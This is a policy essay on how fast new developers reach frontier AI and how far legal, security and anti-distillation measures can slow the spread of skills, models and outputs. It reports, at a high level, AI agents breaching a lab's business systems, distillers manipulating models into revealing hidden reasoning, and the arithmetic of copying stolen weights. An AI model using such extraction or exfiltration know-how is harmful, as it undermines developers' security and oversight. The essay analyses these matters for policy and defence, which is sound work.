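Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, reached a very large scale faster than any other newcomer. It started in July 2023, built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, and released Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Brain Drip. Grok 3 was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company with enough money could therefore go from its founding to the largest known training run in 19 months.

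xAI's next model, Grok 4, took about 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million to train, Epoch AI estimates. In July 2026, a year after its release, it was still the largest known training run.

That compute did not give xAI a lasting lead. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and a comparison with DeepSeek suggests by how much. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, or about level with the best models of August 2025. If Grok 4 was near the frontier when it came out in July 2025, the two models were about equally capable.

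Better methods would account for some of this difference, since V4 Pro came out nine months later. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, it falls 5.6-fold in nine months. That leaves a factor of about nine (52 / 5.6) to be explained by DeepSeek's skill, its use of other companies' models and any waste at xAI. Epoch AI's 80% range for the rate of progress is twofold to 50-fold a year, which would leave a factor of three to 30.

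xAI also had trouble keeping people. Half of its founding team had left by February 2026, Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported. In April its Grok 4.20 scored below Meta's first Muse Spark. By September Grok 4.6 had drawn level with Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so xAI recovered despite those departures. It may have replaced the founders with equally good people, or its remaining staff and its compute may have been enough.

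### Strong teams with less compute

In August 2026 one of the Chinese companies, Moonshot, was ahead of both Meta and xAI, although the Chinese companies should have been far behind if compute were all that mattered. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5 led with 61. Meta and xAI improved their scores within a month, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was then only a point behind them.

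Public tests probably overstate the ability of the Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the previous model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with American models. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider on the private test because that test is harder for models of GLM-5.2's ability. But Zhipu had described its model as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

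In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. UK AISI and CAISI likewise found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

By late 2026, the best of these companies were about three to seven months behind, depending on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days on 3 December, and GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. The eight-month figure for DeepSeek is older. MiniMax's position is less well documented, but in April its M2.7 model and Zhipu's model at the time both scored below Muse Spark.

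A delay of three to eight months is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Zhipu and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and at Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, a tenfold gap should put a developer about a year behind. Distillation could explain the difference. Epoch AI guesses that it saves six to eight months, which would leave a delay of four to six months. That falls within the three-to-eight-month range, but the one-year lag and the saving from distillation are both rough guesses by Epoch AI. Researchers' skill could also explain the difference.

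These companies had also been gaining experience for years. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, and it released its first GLM models in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By November 2025, CAISI was reporting that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models as good as the best in China. A new company without such experience might take much longer to reach that level.

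Money is becoming less of a constraint for at least one newcomer. Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Chips are harder to get because of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

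### Famous founders

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. The company raised $2 billion within five months and has about 100 employees, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*. It released its first full model, the open-weight Inkling, in July 2026.

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). Its training compute was about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inkling was the best American open-weight model at the time, with a score of 41 (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model*, 2026),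 but Kimi K3, which came out the same week, scored 57.

A hundred people with $2 billion could therefore train a large model in 17 months, though not one that matched the leaders. The shortfall was partly by choice, since Thinking Machines was concentrating on models that customers can adapt rather than on test scores, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company also had help from other developers, because the last phase of training used data generated by their open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

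Thinking Machines lost many of its best-known people. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025, and Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were among five more people whose departures Fortune (2026) reported in January. Lilian Weng left in July and reportedly joined OpenAI two days later. She was the fourth co-founder to leave in a year, according to 新智元. The company still released Inkling, so it did not need all of its founders to release a model, but nobody knows how good the model would have been if they had stayed.

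Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with the sole aim of building a safe superintelligence. One co-founder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta a year later. Sutskever told staff and investors that the company still had the compute and team it needed, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

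Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026. The company had no product, revenue or published research. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) described investors' hints that SSI's first model was about to appear, but SSI seems not to have released it by early December. SSI may have failed to build a strong model, or it may be keeping one private. For now its history shows only that money and a famous founder don't guarantee a public model within 30 months.

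Both companies were also competing with much richer ones. Axios's *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued in November 2025 that such start-ups would struggle without enormous amounts of compute, access to data, and investors who could tolerate prolonged losses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100s.

### Public and national projects

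The best-documented public project is the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Its improved version matched o1 on a mathematics exam 15 months after OpenAI announced o1. On difficult science questions, it was closer to the best models of mid-2024. Both results are at the level of the 2024 frontier. The weaker science result may be partly due to the model's size, because a model with 32 billion parameters can store less factual knowledge than a much larger one.

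State-backed organisations have trained models with more compute. Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Aramco, used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model called Metabrain, according to Epoch AI. The K2 Team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, later trained its 375-billion-parameter model and published most of the details. A state that can buy chips can evidently find enough engineers to finish a large training run. But compute alone does not show that a model is good. Meta used more than three times as much as Aramco to train Llama 3.1, and other developers still outpaced it the following year.

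### How many organisations could do it

Epoch AI has counted 33 models released up to mid-2025 that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. They came from 12 developers. The table shows when each developer released its first such model.

| Year | New developers above 10²⁵ operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Inflection, Google | 3 |
| 2024 | Zhipu, Mistral, Anthropic, Aramco, Nvidia, Meta, xAI, ByteDance | 11 |
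| 2025 (first half) | Huawei | 12 |

The number of developers on the list nearly quadrupled in 2024 and then hardly changed, but a fixed compute threshold is becoming a poor test of who can build a strong model. DeepSeek, for example, is not on the list because R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that may belong on it.

Adding DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Thinking Machines gives 17 developers that have trained a strong general model from scratch. Seven of them are Chinese. The recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimated that about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy pretraining, which would bring the world total to roughly 22. But only six of these developers clearly had a model within seven points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's index in early September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.

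Some developers have stopped without losing the ability to train such models. Inflection gave up competing at the frontier in March 2024, after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. In China, fewer teams are now pretraining their own general models, a recruiter told Tech Planet, according to ChinaTechNews. Some may have stopped for commercial reasons, since recruiters also said that general model development had cooled while applications boomed. A company that stopped for such reasons still has its code and records, and perhaps many of its engineers. If the business case improved, or a government paid, it could start again much sooner than a new organisation. Counting only active developers therefore understates how many could build a strong model.

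The number of very large models will probably keep rising. Epoch AI projects that, if past trends continue, about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. There will be fewer developers than models, because most developers release several. Developers in the list above averaged nearly three models each.

### Failures and secret projects

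This record is biased towards success because companies announce models that work and seldom describe those that don't. Outsiders know about Behemoth's troubles mainly because Meta had announced the model before it was finished. A start-up that spent $50 million on a failed training run would have good reason not to disclose it, so newcomers probably fail more often, and take longer, than these histories suggest.

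Investors also chose most of the newcomers because they looked likely to succeed. Sutskever could raise billions before he had a product, and Musk could build a huge cluster for a company with no track record. So the newcomers' results are a poor guide to how an unknown team with the same resources would do.

Few of the recent newcomers built their models without help from other developers' models. Thinking Machines and the Allen Institute trained partly on other models' outputs, and American companies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax of doing so without permission. The newcomers' lag behind the leaders therefore shows how fast a developer can follow when it has stronger models to learn from. They would probably have taken longer if the leaders had withheld their models.

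The record contains no small group working in secret, which is unsurprising given how researchers compile it. Epoch AI looked at companies known to have enough hardware, then at models that scored high on public tests or were widely downloaded. These searches would miss a group that quietly rented chips and never released its model.

Such a group might not need to match Meta or Moonshot. A dozen people with a few million dollars could try to reproduce Olmo 3 from its public recipe, though the Allen Institute, which made Olmo 3, had experienced staff and years of earlier models to build on.

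## Whether policy can hold back people and knowledge

Most newcomers got their know-how by hiring experienced people and reading what others had published. Companies can try to restrict both with contracts, lawsuits and secrecy. Governments can also control who crosses their borders and, in principle, what researchers may study or publish.

### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

A non-compete clause stops an employee who resigns from joining a competitor for a set period. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately join Anthropic.

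Where courts enforce non-compete clauses, people change employers somewhat less often. Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often compared with inventors in states that kept their bans. The effect was larger for narrow specialists. But in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that the repeal also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes.

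British courts enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. Google DeepMind has used such clauses to make people who worked on its Gemini models wait months before joining a rival, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Some senior researchers had to take a year of garden leave, which one former employee called "forever in AI". During garden leave, the company pays them but they can't work for anyone else.

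A year of paid leave between jobs deprives the new employer of a year of the researcher's work, but it does much less to keep a method secret. DeepSeek published a way to train a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1, so a researcher who resigned from OpenAI on the day of the announcement would have had little left to reveal about training such models a year later. Judgement about large training runs goes out of date more slowly, but to keep it from a rival, the old employer may have to pay the researcher millions of dollars not to work.

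The British government now wants to weaken this barrier. On 9 October 2026 it announced legislation to stop non-competes acting as a "drag on innovation", according to Crane's *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026). The month before, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter in which 20 founders objected to long notice periods and garden leave as well as non-competes. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at long notice periods too, according to InternetUA's *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції* (2026). In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects firms to respond to a ban by using more garden leave. The Budget later that month gave employers little clarity about the plan, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

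Britain is copying California because it wants skilled people to move more freely between its companies. A government trying to help its start-ups catch up is unlikely to keep restricting that movement for the sake of safety.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

Companies in California can still sue over stolen secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, unlawful access to data and fraud. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li uploaded the company's source code to a personal cloud account before leaving for OpenAI. A judge barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued.

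xAI's case against OpenAI has gone much worse. Eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging them to steal trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). In June she dismissed an amended version and did not allow another. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and that treating such questions as encouragement to steal could make employers liable whenever they asked them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). xAI has appealed and filed its opening brief in August (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)).

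xAI's early success against Li weakened its second case, against OpenAI. Since Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used anything Li took.

These cases show why the law protects documents better than skill. Copying a file usually leaves a record on a device or an account, and a judge can order someone to delete the copy, but nobody can delete an engineer's memory. A memorised recipe can also be a trade secret, but an engineer's general skill can't, and the two are hard to separate. The exact data mixture of an unreleased model is probably a secret even when an engineer recalls it from memory, while a sense of which jumps in the loss will correct themselves is probably skill. Courts in some American states will assume that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California's courts refuse to, because this would amount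 to enforcing a non-compete.

It is also hard to prove that a rival used a secret to train a model. Beck Reed Riden describes an earlier case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an order against a competitor partly because of the competitor's speed. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed what the competitor demonstrated ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. That argument is weaker for AI models, since good researchers often reproduce a method quickly without stealing anything. If Anthropic did reproduce o1's method in two weeks, a court could infer very little from speed.

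Lawsuits deter people who want to keep working in the same legal system from copying files. They can also make a rival lose a hire or, if it relied on stolen code, some months of work. But a foreign state that shelters an engineer who took files can ignore the judgment, and a small group in hiding may never receive it.

### American export rules and visas

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The employer may need a licence for this "deemed export". The rules exempt permanent residents and published information.

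US export controls do little to protect knowledge of how to train models, because they don't cover most of it. Even for advanced chips, the government's 2023 rules exempted deemed exports so that American companies could keep employing Chinese engineers. The government has been stricter about Americans who work abroad. In October 2022 it barred them from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and American suppliers withdrew staff from Chinese factories within days. A similar rule for AI training could work just as fast, but it would affect only the few Americans who do such work for Chinese developers.

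The government could add training methods to the export control list, but American developers rely heavily on the people this would affect. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China. Researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 38% of the top group at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees. Some will have become permanent residents and so be exempt, but a company would still need licences to share the methods with many of its best people, or would have to keep them away from its most important work.

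US visa policy has become more restrictive since 2025. In May of that year the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, although President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The government then said the fee did not apply to students already in the country who switched to an H-1B. The fee is 5% of a year's pay for a researcher earning $2 million, so the leading companies can easily afford it, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to.

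The argument for restricting the movement of people and knowledge is that people learn in American laboratories and take their skills to a rival. Nuclear history gives this some support. Carrigan found that nearly every successful nuclear weapons programme sent scientists abroad for training in its early years, then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne in the United States. Russia was still training hundreds of Iranians in 2003.

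Most top Chinese AI researchers in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019 were still doing so six years later. Expelling all 100 to stop the other 13 from taking their skills elsewhere could have given China up to 87 more experienced researchers. Something similar happened in 1955, when the United States sent home Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communism, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

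The United States could refuse new foreign students before they learn anything in its laboratories. This would probably have delayed China 15 years ago, but China can now train its own researchers. Johnston and Zegart found that more than half of DeepSeek's contributors had never studied or worked abroad. China employed 28% of the top researchers in MacroPolo's 2022 data, up from 11% three years earlier. Limits on training could do more to hold back a state with money and chips but few specialists, especially if China and Britain adopted them too.

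### China's limits on travel

China is trying to keep its AI specialists in the country. By May 2026 its government agencies had begun requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some had to hand their passports to their employers (The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). In September officials told some founders and executives that their spouses and children would need approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) notes that this is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all the staff who need approval.

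New rules that took effect on 15 September also allow Chinese authorities to stop people from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

Holding people's passports is a much stronger tool than a company's non-compete, because a state can use it to stop a foreign rival from hiring a particular engineer for as long as it likes. Losing their passports also makes it harder for engineers to attend foreign interviews and conferences, where people give away technical details. Nobody has published figures on how many people China's travel curbs have kept in the country.

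China's travel restrictions on AI engineers may also drive people away. Ambitious engineers now have a reason to leave before they become important enough to be listed, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* likewise warned that the restrictions could have the opposite of the intended effect. Engineers who stay in China can still spread their methods abroad by publishing them, as DeepSeek did in its paper on R1.

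### Keeping weapons scientists employed

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and its allies funded peaceful work by weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in such a country. Those who had received Western grants were less willing.

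The feared exodus of Soviet scientists to states building nuclear weapons never came, but the programmes meant to prevent it may not have made much difference. Carrigan notes that the programmes progressed slowly and that such states almost never recruited foreigners for significant roles. Many Soviet scientists did emigrate, but mostly to the West. Western governments watched for Russians leaving the country but paid little attention to Iranians going there for training.

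Leading AI engineers are in no danger of poverty today, so a programme that paid them to work on something harmless would achieve little. That would change if a financial crash or a ban on large training runs put thousands of them out of work at once. The programme would then be cheap compared with a large training run.

### Secrecy and review before publication

A company can withhold its methods without anyone's permission, and the leading AI companies mostly do. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

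An early attempt to hold back a model for safety reasons worked for about half a year. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version in case people used it to mass-produce misleading text. In August two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of donated computing. OpenAI released its own model in November. OpenAI had already published the general method, so the delay came mainly from collecting data and training the copy.

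In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) proposed a more systematic approach. Researchers would assess the risks before publishing, and could delay a result, leave out details or share it only with people they had vetted. The case for this depends on how much small groups rely on published work. A group that can't afford its own experiments has to wait until someone else explains the method, and that explanation can't be withdrawn once it is published.

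Independent discovery is a serious problem for any policy of withholding research. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that withholding a result achieves little if attackers would soon have found it anyway, and that publication can help defenders more than attackers. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a dangerous paper. DeepSeek's 2024 paper describing GRPO was about solving mathematics problems, and few reviewers would have realised that it contained half of the method for training a model like o1.

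Review also affects safety research, which often depends on knowing exactly how a model was trained. Because Olmo 3's training data is public, researchers can check whether reinforcement learning taught the model something new. Secrecy leaves such work to the companies' own staff. It also gives the leading companies more power, and they can describe a commercial secret as a safety measure.

### The attempt to restrict encryption

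The United States has already tried to stop software and technical knowledge from spreading. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, which quickly spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

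Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. By 1999 Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 products from 35 countries other than the United States. That year a federal appeals court ruled that source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption in 2000.

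The controls did hold back large companies, which had to obey them. For years American firms sold foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weak encryption. In 1997 a student broke a key of that strength in three and a half hours. The policy failed to stop individuals, but it delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption by several years. It also left behind a security flaw, because many websites still accepted the weak encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this.

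A training recipe, like encryption software such as PGP, can fit in a book. But PGP ran on any home computer, while using the K2 Team's recipe requires a large cluster. Controls on AI methods could therefore be useful even if many methods leaked, as long as controls on hardware worked.

### Treaties that restrict research

Some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence would also ban the research itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as well as research that could make powerful AI cheaper to build, including work on better training methods.

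The cap on training compute and the ban on research depend on each other. If the compute needed for a given capability level falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. If a research ban cut that rate to 3.2-fold a year, this would take about four years. Without a limit on research, the signatories would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered ordinary computers.

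Enforcement would be difficult because researchers can discover many new methods with eight chips or fewer, and inspectors can't find every machine that small. The draft would therefore rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

A ban could slow progress a lot even if it didn't catch every secret experiment. Most of the field's progress comes from large, well-known employers, and few of their researchers would go on working illegally without pay, colleagues or a chance to publish. Testing an idea at scale would also require large clusters, which inspectors can find. AI agents weaken this argument, because a secret project that uses them to run experiments needs fewer people, so there are fewer who might report it.

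The other objections depend on who signs the treaty. A treaty that binds the leading companies would concentrate power less than voluntary secrecy does, because those companies would have to stop too. But a state that continued in secret would gain more from each discovery, because nobody else would be making them. Somebody would also have to decide which safety research to allow, because studying how RL produces reward hacking could also teach people to do better RL. No government has adopted such a treaty, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work.

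### How long each measure delays different actors

A measure delays an actor only if it blocks the actor's fastest available route, as Commey's model implies. The estimates in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these delays directly.

| Measure | State | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competes and garden leave | None | Up to a year for one hire, a few months at most for a whole project | None |
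| Trade-secret suits | None | Some months if it relied on stolen files | Little |
| American visa and export rules | None for China, perhaps one to three years for a state with few specialists | A few months | Little |
| Chinese travel limits | A few months if it hoped to recruit in China | A few months at most | None |
| Secrecy at the leading companies | A few months if it has strong researchers | A few months if it has strong researchers | Four to six months if a follower publishes, possibly years if none does |
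| Treaty on research, if the United States and China comply | About two years or more | About two years or more | About two years or more |

The estimate that visa and export rules would delay a state by one to three years assumes that the state has able engineers who have never trained a large model. Some people have reached the top of the field in three or four years, but these engineers would need less time because they would only have to reproduce an older model. AI agents could shorten the delay.

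Most of these measures do not affect a small group, because it would not hire a star researcher or apply for many visas. It depends on published methods, so it is affected more by whether the strongest followers keep publishing than by any law now in force. Even if all publication stopped, it could still use any open-weight model whose makers had already applied the secret method.

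## Whether policy can hold back models, outputs and data

A finished model is a set of files, so a single theft or upload can put it permanently out of its maker's control. Companies can guard the files, limit what customers get from a model, or keep the model to themselves. Governments can require some of these measures or add their own.

### Guarding weights and methods

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposed five levels of security against them. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against organised criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 against the most capable states when the theft is one of their top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. It was still a draft that year, so probably no company had met it.

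The size of a model's weights helps a company protect them from theft. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about six hours. If the company limits all traffic leaving the cluster to 10 megabits per second, copying them takes 26 days, which gives the company much longer to notice the theft.

Limits on traffic do little to protect training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The main defence it proposes is to divide up the knowledge so that employees learn only what they need. Protecting methods against highly capable states could also take isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. Some of these measures might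 need government support and years of preparation.

Dividing up the knowledge also conflicts with how companies train models. Luan said that every stage of a large training run affects the others, so somebody has to understand all of them. A company could limit knowledge of the whole process to a few people, but the rest would probably work more slowly, and losing one of those few would harm the company more.

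The stronger protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were not meant to stop the most capable states. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the next generation of models would need better security and alignment than the company then had. Anthropic therefore postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

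The month before, the security start-up Cathedral had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Anthropic said that nobody had accessed its weights, source code or customers' conversations and that it closed the route the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Cathedral did reach meeting notes, internal chat messages and details of pay and job offers, but these came from sales, personnel and IT systems, so they may have contained little about training. A similar breach of the research staff's messages could reveal a method without touching any source code.

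### Selling answers without giving away the model

A distiller can buy a model's answers and train another model on them, without breaking in to steal the weights. The leading companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models this way, but the terms are hard to enforce abroad. Huxiu notes that American prosecutors have trouble reaching people overseas who break computer fraud law, and that a trade-secrets case would have to link the copied answers to a rival's abilities. The companies therefore also check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts.

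AI developers have concentrated on protecting the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tested how useful this reasoning is for copying a model by training other models on it. Those trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but copying is still useful.

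Distillers have also found ways round the restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the company's models into revealing their hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their defences. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI reports that one kind of extraction worked 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

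Even a 99% cut in a distiller's exchanges with a model could leave it with a useful amount of data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. If only 1% of them had gone through, at Lambert's lower figure of 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba would still have had 15 billion tokens. DeepSeek made its copies of R1 with about 4 billion, though training a model for long agent tasks probably takes more.

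These defences cost the seller money because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing traffic that ran to trillions of tokens. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $15 million. O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers, who need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

One company's defences achieve much less if distillers can switch to another provider. Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* offers lessons for the rest of the industry. But a provider that does nothing keeps the distillers' business, so voluntary cooperation may not last.

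A company that sells a model to the public can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but it can't prevent it, because it is selling the model's answers and any customer can save them. Fedasiuk (2026) argues for this reason in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable. He also thinks that if a ban did work, it would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. He wants the government to impose sanctions for large-scale fraud instead.

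### American action on distillation

By December 2026 the American government had accused and threatened Chinese developers over distillation, but Congress had passed no law aimed at it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, as of mid-October the government had not used distillation as grounds to put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

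The main bill, H.R. 8283, would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that extract abilities from American models. Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed it. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to enact it.

A weaker bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears China is deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind and copying American models for 5 to 10% of the cost. Voluntary guidance would help companies that want to stop distillers, but it wouldn't change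 the incentives of a provider that profits from them.

The government can act much faster when it deals with a company directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Such a broad order also affects customers in allied countries and perhaps many of the company's own researchers.

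### Controls on exporting and publishing weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. A rule issued in January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with exceptions for close allies. At the time, no model was publicly known to have used that much compute. In May, two days before companies were due to comply, the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

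The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. This was sensible, since there is little point in requiring a license to export a model when a better one is free. But it meant that foreign developers could have narrowed the rule's coverage by releasing better open-weight models.

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. Supporters of openness argue that published models increase competition, let outsiders study safety and free users from dependence on a few companies. Every release brings these benefits, but only models above some capability level pose serious dangers. Testing each model for dangerous abilities before publication would therefore make more sense than banning open weights altogether.

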